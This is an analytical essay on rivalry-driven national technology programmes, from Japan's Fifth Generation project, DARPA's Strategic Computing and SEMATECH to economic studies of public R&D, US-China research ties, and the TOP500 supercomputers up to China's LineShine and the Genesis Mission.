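### Two plans for thinking machines

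In the early 1980s, American computer makers worried about competition from Japan. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. *Japan's Fifth Generation Project* describes it as a ten-year national programme to lead the world in AI, with the country's main technology companies taking part. The planners wanted machines that would draw inferences from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. According to Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*, a 1983 book on the project by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck became required reading on Capitol Hill and added to the alarm.

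DARPA answered with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". AI programs were to run a thousand times faster. DARPA planned to demonstrate the results in a vehicle that found its own way across hostile ground, an assistant that responded to a fighter pilot's spoken commands, and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) that advised naval commanders.

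DARPA's plan called for $600 million. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, put the extra spending between 1983 and 1993 at $1 billion. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they had finished, after a long dispute over control of the findings, so the book is hardly an official defence. They conclude that the programme had some remarkable technical successes but never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. DARPA kept the parts that worked, above all computers that use many processors in parallel, and continued the work under the name "high performance computing". Japan had a similar disappointment, as its engineers built faster machines but, as Gizmodo puts it, couldn't make them "smarter".

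The American planners wanted a machine running at ten billion instructions a second to see, hear, speak and think like a person. An ordinary desktop computer now performs at least ten times as many operations a second. In the earlier compute formula, they underestimated R, the amount of computing still to come, by more than any plausible budget could have covered. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature.

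Some of this would have happened without Japan. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, already wanted to restore the basic research budgets that had shrunk in the 1970s, and the initiative brought together many existing projects. The Reagan administration was raising defence spending in any case. Roland and Shiman also mention the Falklands War of 1982, which showed how vulnerable a modern force could be to "smart" weapons. Japan's project added urgency and an argument that Congress would accept.

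Rivalry with Japan also seems to have encouraged DARPA to make promises. Its director, Robert Cooper, was able to sell the programme to Washington because he was willing to name specific military applications, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Kahn thought naming them was close to a fool's errand, since nobody knew what the research would yield. Without the Japanese project, DARPA would probably have run a smaller programme and promised less, and it might have funded different research. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web during the same years with virtually no financial support, and wonders what would have happened had DARPA spent the money on networks.

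### Chip makers pool their research

American chip makers had a more immediate problem with Japan. In the late 1970s the Japanese government brought its chip companies together for joint research on chips with very many transistors, known as very large scale integration (VLSI). *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that observers in both countries believed these projects had greatly advanced the Japanese firms, but also cites a later, more sceptical assessment. Japanese companies went on to dominate the market for memory chips. During the 1980s the American share of the world market for chip-making equipment fell from 75% to 40%.

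In 1987 a Defense Department advisory board warned that this decline might threaten national security. That year and the next, 14 American companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve their chip manufacturing. An early priority was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 micrometres. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year, half the budget. The consortium turned away a Japanese-owned firm that tried to join in 1988.

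American producers recovered in the 1990s, and many in the industry gave SEMATECH part of the credit. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, consider that claim extremely hard to test and ask the narrower question of whether members changed their research spending.

Their reasoning starts from the membership fee, which for most firms was 1% of chip sales. With 14 members of equal size and the government matching every dollar, the fees funded joint research costing 28% of one member's sales. Suppose a dollar of joint research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research. The member can then cut its own research by 28θ% of sales without being worse off. After paying the fee, it spends (28θ − 1)% of sales less in total. Even if θ is only 0.1, the saving is 1.8% of sales, for firms that had been spending about 10% of sales on research. If SEMATECH instead persuaded firms to pay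 for research that would mostly have benefited others, total spending should have risen.

Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members, using accounts from 71 chip companies between 1970 and 1993, and estimated that membership cut total research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as a sign that firms were sharing work they would otherwise have repeated. On this reading the subsidy was hard to justify, because companies already have good reason to share such work.

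Flamm and Wang found substantial errors in the reported results. After they corrected the errors and added many more firms, there was still some evidence of a modest fall in spending, but the estimates were imprecise and varied with the companies and years included. They also argue that a fall would not be conclusive, because firms that plan their research together may spend less even when some of the benefit goes to others. Irwin and Klenow's data included only six of the 14 founding members.

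Flamm and Wang put more trust in what SEMATECH's members did when public money ended in 1996. The members kept funding it, and contributed more than before. That is good evidence that most of them found it useful, although three firms had left by 1993, unhappy that so much of the money was going to equipment makers. It doesn't show that SEMATECH caused the recovery, because the government had also taken major trade measures against Japan at the time, as CSIS's *Implementing the CHIPS Act* notes, and exchange rates moved too.

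SEMATECH's member companies would probably have cooperated somewhat without a subsidy, since the savings were large and Congress had loosened the antitrust rules in 1984. It is much less certain that 14 competitors would have agreed on a shared laboratory without a common enemy. In 1992 SEMATECH set a goal of shortening the time between generations of chip technology. In 1995 it brought in foreign companies to speed up the move to larger silicon wafers, and by 2003 five of its 13 members were foreign. Some of its most direct work on the pace of technology therefore came after it had stopped treating foreign producers as the enemy.

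### Budgets, buyers and ripe technology

| Programme | Public money | Did a working version exist at the start? | Did the state buy the product? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARPA's computing office, 1962–70 | $9 million a year, rising to $23 million | Yes, for time-sharing | Seldom; it mostly funded research | Industry took up time-sharing within about five years |
| Apollo and Minuteman II chips | Most of US chip output until at least 1965 | Yes | Yes | Cheap chips came sooner |
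| Ryad | No dependable figure | Yes, IBM's | Yes | Many machines and a lasting lag |
| Fifth Generation | No dependable figure | No | No | Faster computers without the promised AI |
| Strategic Computing | About $1 billion extra over ten years | No | Planned, for the armed services | Advances in parallel computing without the promised AI |
| SEMATECH | About $100 million a year until 1996 | Yes; it improved existing methods | No | Useful to most members; disputed role in the recovery |

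Budget size explains little. ARPA's computing office had $15 million in 1965, worth about $50 million in mid-1980s money, which is half of what Strategic Computing added in an average year.

The Pentagon also ran two chip programmes side by side, which allows a closer comparison. DARPA's VLSI programme, which shared little but its name with the Japanese projects, started in 1978 and grew from under $15 million in 1979 to over $93 million in 1982. It let university researchers publish freely and gave them a service that turned an electronic design into a working chip within four to ten weeks. Its results included processor designs that Sun Microsystems and other new companies built into their computers. The other programme, on very high speed integrated circuits, spent more than $900 million over the 1980s. It restricted publication and required direct military relevance, and few of its chips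 reached a weapon. The National Research Council quotes one analyst as concluding that R&D could not solve a procurement problem.

State buying helps most when a product works but is too expensive for anyone else. That was true of chips in 1962 and later of Sun's workstations, which were powerful single-user computers. Universities spending DARPA money accounted for 80% of Sun's sales in its first year. The plan for Strategic Computing included future customers from the beginning, but researchers never produced the intelligent machines those customers were supposed to buy.

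So ripeness looks like the best explanation of the three, but anyone can call a technology ripe after it has succeeded. DARPA's managers thought theirs was ripe in 1983 because chips and computer designs were improving quickly, and they were right about those parts. A stricter test is whether somebody could already show the whole thing working, however slow or expensive it was. Time-sharing, integrated circuits and the manufacturing methods that SEMATECH set out to improve pass this test, but a computer that could see, talk and reason fails it. Six famous programmes can't prove a rule, and the test would also reject some gambles worth taking, but a planner could at least have applied it at the time.

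Rivalry can bring funding and a reason to buy technology, but it can't supply missing knowledge. It also tends to determine when a government acts, whether or not the technology is ready. DARPA launched its AI programme in 1983 because Japan had launched one in 1982. Kennedy set the goal of a moon landing in 1961, and it was a coincidence that Fairchild's first chips began to appear in computer designs that same year.

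## What economists have measured about rivalry, public research and broken ties

Economists have studied hundreds of budget decisions and the careers of hundreds of thousands of scientists, which gives them more evidence than six famous programmes could. Their results bear on whether public money adds to research or just replaces private money, and on how much research suffers when rivals cut their ties.

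The effects of public research are hard to isolate because governments tend to fund fields that already look promising, and those fields might have done well anyway. Economists therefore look for funding that was motivated by something else, such as rivalry with another country. Congress, for example, paid for a moon landing because of the Soviet Union, regardless of the prospects of American manufacturing at the time. Several studies use rivalry in this way to measure the effects of public research, but few set out to measure the effects of rivalry itself.

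### How much private money follows public money

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) asked whether government research and development (R&D) increases or displaces private R&D. They used industry data from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and company data from France. In the version published in 2025, they explain that they isolate the effect of government funding by predicting how much defence R&D should change and using only the part of the funding that follows this prediction. They find that 10% more government-funded R&D in an industry or company leads to 5% to 6% more privately funded R&D there.

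The ratio between those percentages is an elasticity, here 0.5 to 0.6. To turn it into money, we also need to know how large the two budgets are:

extra private R&D per extra public dollar = elasticity × (private R&D ÷ public R&D).

Suppose a government spends $10 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $20 billion. If the government adds 10%, or $1 billion, companies then add 5% to 6%, or $1 billion to $1.2 billion, so total research spending rises by $2 billion to $2.2 billion. If companies had been spending only $5 billion, they would add $250 million to $300 million. Crowding out, in which companies cut their research spending when the government raises its own, corresponds to a negative elasticity. At an elasticity of −0.5, companies spending $20 billion would cut $1 billion, leaving total research spending unchanged.

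In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, results revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens studied the United States as a whole. They found 257 large changes between 1947 and 2019 in the R&D budgets of the five federal agencies that pay for most public research. They read presidential speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress had made each change, and set aside 46 that were reactions to short-term economic conditions, such as a recession or an oil shock. Most of the others served a mission, such as building missile submarines or putting a man on the moon. They then followed the economy for 15 years after each change, controlling statistically for earlier trends in productivity, research and technology share prices.

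Their figures allow a rough check on the elasticity. Companies paid for about 55% of American R&D in the postwar decades and defence agencies for 24%. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, reports an elasticity of 0.43 for defence research from the first draft of the OECD study. At that elasticity, each extra defence dollar should bring in about one private dollar (0.43 × 55/24). Fieldhouse and Mertens find a similar effect at first. About five years after a defence increase, the accumulated stock of private R&D is up to 85 cents higher for each dollar added to the defence stock, but it later falls to as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. Companies may have brought work forward and then cut back, in which case the defence money affected the timing of private research more than the amount. Civilian research brought in at most 20 cents per dollar.

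These results suggest that public funding leads to considerable research that wouldn't have happened otherwise, at least for some years, but they are hard to apply to AI. If AI research spending were split like AI computing, with companies paying for 80%, an elasticity of 0.5 would imply that each extra public dollar leads companies to spend two more of their own. But the elasticity is an average over many industries, and in AI both chips and engineers are scarce.

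More spending can also raise the pay of existing researchers, but Fieldhouse and Mertens found some evidence that it adds new ones, with a delay roughly as long as a doctorate. After an increase in civilian R&D spending that raised the government's stock of R&D by 1%, the number of researchers rose by up to 0.5% within three to eight years. About ten years after the increase, the number of new science and engineering doctorates was more than 1% higher.

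### What the research produced

Economists usually measure what research does for an economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in workers and equipment doesn't explain. After the same 1% civilian increase, productivity didn't clearly change for several years, but was about 0.2% higher within 15 years. Part of that gain came from schools, roads and other public works that states and cities built over the same period. Without that part, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate an effect of 0.11%, with a 95% range of 0.09% to 0.15%.

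In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate a return of 140% to 210%. A dollar added to the civilian research stock therefore raises yearly output by $1.40 to $2.10, though the stock loses about 16% of its value each year. The paper's first version gave 150% to 300%, so revision has lowered the upper end without changing the conclusion. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite recent work that supports theirs. A 2025 study by Gazzani and co-authors finds that publicly funded patents return roughly twice as much as wholly private ones. In 2024 Dyèvre, using company accounts matched to patents, attributed about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth to falling government R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens put that share at a fifth to a quarter.

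Fieldhouse and Mertens could not reach a similar conclusion for defence. Their basic estimate is −0.13%, with a range of −1.20% to 0.04%, and other versions go as high as 0.20%, so the effect could be positive or negative. Secrecy is one likely reason, since a company can't build on results it never sees. The Pentagon's two chip programmes of the 1980s fit this explanation, since the open one produced the designs that new companies used. The kind of work also differs. Up to 66 cents of an extra defence dollar goes to developing products, while up to 32 cents of an extra civilian dollar goes to basic research. But the benefits of military research may take more than 15 years to appear. A 2025 study by Antolin-Diaz and Surico, which Fieldhouse and Mertens also discuss, finds that increases in military spending raise output and productivity in the long run, and attributes this to a larger share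 of the budget going to research.

Research inspired by a rival can still raise productivity. The United States created NASA in response to Sputnik, though these figures count its budget as civilian. Measured separately, NASA spending raised productivity about as much as other civilian research did, but the gains came later. When Fieldhouse and Mertens drop the late 1950s and early 1960s from their data, their estimate becomes much less certain. Their case for public research therefore relies on the years when the United States was racing the Soviet Union, and on an agency that tried to pass its technology on to industry.

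*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) finds that research by NASA contractors during the space race increased output, jobs and investment in space-related manufacturing, but that the programme's wider economic effects were modest. The paper uses declassified CIA documents to identify which industries in which American counties already specialised in space-relevant technologies before the race began. NASA's spending in those places was therefore not a response to anything they had recently done, so the paper could compare them with others. The study covers 1947 to 1992, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*. In a Florida State University (2026) account of the work, Kantor calls the geopolitical benefits real and the economic ones "far more targeted and mission-driven than people often assume".

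The two results are less contradictory than they look. A comparison between counties can't detect a benefit that reaches every county equally, such as a better computer that anyone can buy. National figures include such benefits, but also the effects of everything else that happened in the 1960s, which statistical controls can only partly remove. Clancy, in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, adds that the results of one programme may not represent government research in general. I would rely more on the national study for public research as a whole, and more on the county study for the moon programme, because the county study has a clearer comparison group.

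In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected all the inventions funded by the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran American research during the Second World War. The office's spending was one of the largest public investments in applied research in the country's history. The places that received its contracts developed clusters of high-technology companies that lasted until at least the 1970s, apparently because inventors and companies benefited from being near each other. American invention also shifted permanently towards the technologies the office had funded. ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) notes that the study measures innovation by counting patents, which show when someone claimed an invention but give little indication of its quality.

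In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat point out that the Manhattan Project, which supporters of a state AI programme often cite, was one of dozens of programmes started by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development. They also warn about the limits of generalising from that war. In wartime a government can direct scientists and factories in ways that a peacetime rivalry seldom allows.

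### What broken ties cost

Rivalry can also damage research already under way. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) measured what happened after relations between the United States and China worsened in 2016. They used public CVs covering 129,223 doctoral students and publication records covering 273,316 researchers in the United States. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group most exposed to the tensions, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

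The study's comparison groups varied by question. For students and for researchers in America, it compared people who had ethnically Chinese names with everyone else. For citations, it used Britain to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the quarrel with China. To see whether scientists in China suffered, it compared those who had mostly cited American work with those who had mostly cited British work.

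| Outcome from 2016 to 2019 | Estimated change | Two standard errors either side |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnically Chinese students entering US doctoral programmes | −3.5 percentage points | −5.0 to −1.9 |
| Ethnically Chinese graduates of US universities taking a first job in the US | −3.6 points | −5.5 to −1.7 |
| American share of references in papers from China | −1.4 points | −2.3 to −0.5 |
| Chinese share of references in US papers | −0.02 points | −0.2 to +0.1 |
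| Papers by ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | −8% | −10 to −6 |
| Papers by researchers in China who relied on US work | −2% | −6 to +1 |

About 24% of students in the sample enrolled in the United States, so a fall of 3.5 points is a 15% decline. The fall was larger, at 5.7 points, among students from the best universities. Citations to recent, highest-impact American papers fell the most. Ethnically Chinese researchers in America were 10% more likely to stop publishing, which Flynn and colleagues translate into about 1,858 extra departures. Some of these researchers may have continued their work at companies that don't publish.

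In the 2024 version of the study, the estimated fall was 16% for enrolment and up to 6% for productivity, Fortune (2024) reported. In the May 2025 revision, the enrolment figure was almost unchanged, but the estimated fall in productivity grew to between 8% and 11%, depending on the measure. The productivity estimate therefore depends more on the researchers' choices than the enrolment estimate does.

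Fear seems to explain more of these declines than official measures do. The declines started in 2016, but the main measures, including the Justice Department's China Initiative against Chinese espionage in universities, came in 2018. Researchers with no professional ties to China also published less. Flynn and colleagues cite a survey of scientists of Chinese descent in which 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers. A shortage of Chinese graduate students may have worsened the declines in laboratories that had depended on them.

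Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, studied a narrower shock, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, investigated scientists' foreign ties. They followed over 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. The first group's output fell relative to the second group's, especially when the researchers counted citations as well as papers. ABC 17 News reported a 10% fall in impact, measured by citations. Because both groups had foreign partners, a general decline in international work can't explain the difference.

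The two studies seem to disagree about China. Flynn and colleagues find no clear loss among scientists there, though their estimate is also compatible with a fall of about 5%. But SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that the United States and China both published less than the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020 in the fields that the investigations affected most. The results differ partly because the studies make different comparisons. Flynn and colleagues compare Chinese scientists who read American work with those who read British work, so they would miss any harm that fell equally on all Chinese scientists. SCCEI's comparison with the rest of the world would detect that harm, but it could also pick up the effects of other events in those two years, including the start of the pandemic.

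Neither study covers much of the recent period. The CVs and papers in the first end in 2019, before the chip controls and the second Trump administration's visa measures, and the second mainly concerns medicine. The damage could easily have grown since. Britta Glennon, who co-wrote the first study, told R&D World that a large body of work shows that when researchers lose a collaborator, it "permanently hurts their productivity". Scientists can also change subject, and *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a way of adapting. A count of papers would miss such changes.

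Academic losses also don't necessarily extend to companies. In a 2025 study cited by Flynn and colleagues, Sim and Hong found that the tensions led highly skilled Chinese immigrants in American companies to work harder.

### From output to arrival dates

None of these studies measures when anyone first reached a technical capability, but we can convert some of their results into time if we make strong assumptions.

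If Congress permanently added enough civilian research to raise the government's R&D stock by 10%, the addition would cost about 0.66% of GDP, since the stock has averaged 6.6% of GDP. Maintaining it would cost 16% of that sum every year. The estimate is that productivity rises 0.11% for each 1% increase in the stock, so productivity would end up about 1.1% higher. Productivity grew by 0.87% a year between 2010 and 2021, so the economy would reach a given level of productivity about 15 months sooner, or 12 to 21 months sooner over the estimate's 95% range.

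The wait for this gain is much longer than the time it saves. Government R&D stocks peaked eight to ten years after Congress approved the money, and the effect on productivity became clear only after eight to fifteen years. If compute grows fivefold each year, a capability that needs 10,000 times today's compute is less than six years away, so research funded now would mostly arrive too late to change that date. Buying computers or power stations can have a faster effect, but these estimates don't measure it.

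This estimate of the effect of broken ties assumes that the frontier advances in proportion to the number of papers American researchers publish. Ethnically Chinese researchers are about 17% of the American sample. If they publish about as much as their colleagues, an 8.2% fall in their output lowers the total by about 1.4%, which delays the frontier by five days a year, or seven weeks over a decade. In a field where they did 40% of the work, the delay would be twelve days a year.

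Comparing the 15 months with the seven weeks does not show that the speed-up view is right. The 15 months come from civilian research, which a government could fund without any rival, and the 10% increase is only an example. The seven weeks come from four years of fairly mild tension. Papers are also a poor measure of progress at the frontier, because a few hundred people may matter more there than the other hundred thousand, and the most able students were the most likely to stay away.

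Many of the students who avoided the United States went to universities in other English-speaking countries, while the number choosing China did not rise. If they do equally good work in their new countries, the United States loses time in reaching new technology, but the world may lose very little. Moretti and colleagues find that government R&D in one country also raises private R&D in the same industry abroad, so a national estimate can miss part of the benefit of public research. Their data come from OECD countries, mostly American allies, and can't show how much a rival such as China gains.

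A larger limitation is that these studies can't estimate the net effect of rivalry, because no data set shows the same countries without it. If fear of China led Congress to raise every laboratory's budget, a comparison of ethnically Chinese scientists with their colleagues would miss the benefit, since both groups would share it. Studies of spending include the contracts that the space race produced but can't measure the value of the joint work that Soviet and American engineers never did.

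## National supercomputers and private AI data centres

Supercomputing has a public record of who led and when, which the economists' data lack. The TOP500 ranking has appeared twice a year since 1993, so we can see what each government did after losing the lead.

### Reactions at the top of the list

In June 2002 Japan's Earth Simulator, which NEC had built for climate and earthquake research, took first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, at almost five times the speed of the American weapons computer it displaced. Some American scientists compared the shock to Sputnik. Congress responded with the Department of Energy High-End Computing Revitalization Act, which President Bush signed on 30 November 2004. IBM's BlueGene/L had already regained the lead for the United States earlier that month, and IBM had started the Blue Gene project in 1999, so the law can't have sped up that machine.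 The law had a slower effect by authorising large shared computers for civilian scientists. The Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee became a centre for them and later housed Frontier, the first exascale machine on the list.

China first had the world's fastest supercomputer in 2010 (Reuters, *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026). That machine, Tianhe-1A, used Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Tianhe-2, which took the lead in 2013, also ran on Intel chips, and its owners planned to roughly double its speed with newer ones. In 2015 the US government refused Intel a licence to supply the newer chips and restricted sales to four Chinese supercomputing institutions, which it suspected of nuclear weapons work.

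A year after the American block, Sunway TaihuLight took first place with Chinese processors and nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. Its development must have begun before the block, although many people credited the block with producing it. A year is too short to design a new processor and build a machine of more than ten million cores around it, and a Sunway computer with Chinese chips had been running since 2011. The block did delay Tianhe-2's upgrade, which came two or three years late, around 2018, and used Chinese accelerators (chips that speed up particular kinds of calculation, as GPUs do). By then China's leading teams were designing their own chips, so the same kind of block could hardly have worked again.

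The US Energy Department first planned an exascale machine for 2023. In late 2016, a few months after China's TaihuLight appeared, it moved the target to 2021. Frontier reached exascale on the June 2022 TOP500 list, a year after the new target and a year before the old one. If TaihuLight prompted the change, rivalry may have brought the machine forward by about a year. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* describes how such targets attract investment but also lead buyers to hold on to their budgets and wait for the milestone machine.

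China then stopped disclosing its best machines. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* dates the change to about 2021, Pilz and colleagues to 2022 and Reuters to 2023. Two large systems, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, became known through papers that scientists entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, has said for years that Chinese researchers told him they weren't permitted to submit results. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) still described several exascale-class Chinese systems as known but unlisted. If one of them was working at full speed in 2021, as many in the field believe, China reached exascale first and chose not to announce it. Unreported machines would also be hard to cover in an agreement.

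Here are some of the machines that led the list, with their speeds when they first did so:

| First led | Machine | LINPACK speed (FLOP/s) | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator, Japan | 3.6 × 10^13 | NEC |
| November 2004 | BlueGene/L, US | 7.1 × 10^13 | IBM |
| November 2010 | Tianhe-1A, China | 2.6 × 10^15 | Intel and Nvidia |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2, China | 3.4 × 10^16 | Intel |
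| June 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight, China | 9.3 × 10^16 | Chinese |
| June 2018 | Summit, US | 1.2 × 10^17 | IBM and Nvidia |
| June 2020 | Fugaku, Japan | 4.2 × 10^17 | Fujitsu |
| June 2022 | Frontier, US | 1.1 × 10^18 | AMD |
| November 2024 | El Capitan, US | 1.7 × 10^18 | AMD |
| June 2026 | LineShine, China | 2.2 × 10^18 | Chinese |

The speed of the top supercomputer grew about 2,600-fold in the 14 years between the Earth Simulator and TaihuLight, or 1.75-fold a year, and 24-fold in the ten years between TaihuLight and LineShine, or 1.37-fold a year. The slower period was the decade when relations between the United States and China were at their worst.

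The Next Platform dates the slowdown in supercomputing to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling, the long period in which smaller transistors also needed proportionally less power. Afterwards, a much faster machine needed a much larger electricity supply, with or without a rival, so the slowdown does not show that rivalry slowed progress. Progress might have been even slower without the contest, but two governments that badly wanted to win could not restore the old pace.

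### What LineShine shows about export controls

China's LineShine supercomputer scored 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s in June 2026, against El Capitan's 1.809 × 10^18. It was still first in November, when TOP500 (2026) recorded no change in the top ten and no other big system from China. Work on the hardware started in 2023, according to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). China therefore took about three years to build the world's fastest listed machine, during which it could not freely buy the best AI chips or the best chipmaking equipment.

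The Shenzhen supercomputing centre does not name the designer or manufacturer of the processor, called the LX2. Tom's Hardware cites an analyst firm's view that Huawei designed it. It also suggests that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC manufactured it, but only because China cannot use the obvious foreign alternatives. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calls the processors, network, storage and system software homegrown. That is mostly fair, though the LX2 uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company.

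The LX2 can compete with American chips on the 64-bit arithmetic scientists prefer, but it is much slower for AI. By Dongarra's figures, one LX2 performs up to 60 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 40 trillion for Nvidia's B200. At 16 bits, a common format for training AI, the LX2 reaches 241 trillion. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, four years before LineShine appeared, does about 990 trillion, roughly four times as many, on almost the same power (700 watts, against 690 for the LX2).

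LineShine did poorly on HPL-MxP, a mixed-precision test, where it came fourth. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes a test in which the computer does most of the calculation in low precision and then refines the answer step by step. LineShine reached 7.92 × 10^18 FLOP/s, 3.6 times its LINPACK score, while El Capitan reached 16.7 × 10^18, 9.2 times its own. LineShine's LX2 does exactly four times as many operations at 16 bits as at 64, so 3.6 is close to the limit of the hardware and better software could add very little.

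The test may slightly understate LineShine's performance. Lockwood explains in *HPL MxP* that halving the precision roughly doubles a machine's score for solving the same problem, which is why the organisers now require at least 16 bits. The LX2 performs relatively better with 8-bit whole numbers, which developers often use to run finished AI models, but the rules exclude them.

I suspect LineShine lacks GPUs because of both chip scarcity and design preference, so their absence doesn't prove that American controls worked. According to Reuters, the machine has no advanced AI chips probably because the tools to make them are still under those controls. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* instead presents the design as a way to avoid wasting time moving data between processors and GPUs. Japan also built Fugaku without GPUs, and nobody was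 denying it chips. Huawei makes dedicated AI chips, so China had some to use, but if good ones are hard to get, a country has better uses for them than a science machine.

LineShine is a capable machine for scientific work. On HPCG, a test that moves data around in the irregular way many scientific programs do, it scored 22.0 × 10^15 FLOP/s, against 17.4 × 10^15 for El Capitan and 0.37 × 10^15 for TaihuLight. In the ten years between TaihuLight and LineShine, the Chinese flagship's LINPACK score rose 24-fold and its HPCG score 59-fold. One would expect the opposite pattern from a team building for the LINPACK ranking. Dongarra describes a simulation of the whole Earth system on a one-kilometre grid that covers about a year of climate per day of computing. Another project screened ten trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours. The people who ran the machine reported these results themselves,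 but several teams using it became Gordon Bell finalists, so other specialists have taken the work seriously.

The controls do seem to make Chinese computing less energy-efficient. China's LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts and El Capitan draws 29.7, so LineShine needs 42% more power for 21% more speed. The extra power is tolerable for one supercomputer but would be a much bigger problem for a company running a hundred times as many chips.

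For 64-bit computing, denial affected how China built its machines more than when it built them. LineShine passed El Capitan 19 months after El Capitan first topped the list, and the unlisted machines suggest that China at times did not lag at all.

China's reasons for making LineShine public are less clear. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that the machine's speed didn't surprise him but China's wish for recognition did. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thinks China wants to persuade the world that export controls are useless. Because the machine is all Chinese, Washington also has no foreign supplier to cut off in response. Tom's Hardware mentions a report that LineShine had no public funding, which would make it an unusual example of state competition in computing. That report needs better evidence, since a national centre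 co-designed the machine and houses it.

### How far state machines are from the AI frontier

The quickest way to compare machines for AI is by the number of H100 chips that would match their computing speed. LineShine's 16-bit peak of about 11 × 10^18 FLOP/s equals that of some 11,000 H100s. El Capitan has roughly 45,000 AMD accelerators, each about as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million H100s. El Capitan has about 0.3% of that capacity and LineShine less than 0.1%.

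LineShine is a small part even of China's computing capacity. Global Times quotes an official who put the country's "intelligent computing capacity" at 2,592 × 10^18 operations a second in September 2026, up 146% in a year. If these are 16-bit operations, as they usually are in such figures, LineShine supplies about 0.4% of the total.

Companies own most of the rest, or 80% of the total by Pilz and colleagues' count. Epoch AI, using a slightly different measure, estimates that five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Pilz and colleagues also judged that Colossus, a data centre built by Elon Musk's xAI, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. Few of these companies submit machines to the TOP500. Goodrich told Reuters that if they did, LineShine "would not crack the top five".

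Electrical power gives a second, cruder comparison. Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026 puts xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, or 22 times LineShine's 42. At the yearly doubling that Pilz and colleagues found, 22-fold growth takes about four and a half years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since LineShine's comes from its LINPACK run and Colossus 2's is the capacity of a whole site. Power also doesn't measure how much computing the chips do. An LX2 does much less AI arithmetic per watt than an H100, so the gap in useful AI computing must be wider than 22 to 1.

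Only 27 of the 500 supercomputers in the November 2026 ranking were new, the fewest ever. Tom's Hardware attributes this to AI data centres taking the hardware, and notes that the combined speed of all 500 machines rose just 4.4% in six months.

Demand from AI companies is the most likely reason that the number of new systems on the TOP500 list fell from 45 in November 2025 to 27 within a year. Turnover has been declining since 2008, and TOP500 (2020) announced a record low before the AI boom, but the latest fall is too abrupt for that trend to explain. The list is also incomplete because some owners never submit results. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* names China's national laboratories and an American centre in Illinois.

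An intelligence agency might well own a cluster that no list includes. A secret machine of LineShine's size is believable, but one that leads the world in AI is much less so. A cluster as big as Colossus 2 would need about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces, plus hundreds of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers whose output analysts follow closely.

### A Manhattan Project on a research budget

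The main American response is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. Led by the Energy Department, it aims to combine the government's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories with AI in a single platform to speed up research. Its managers now hope to double the productivity of American R&D. The launch drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

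The Genesis Mission has far less funding than the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year, a share that would be more than $100 billion today. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to their models. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that the first 278 projects were announced in July, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives a first-year total of 297.

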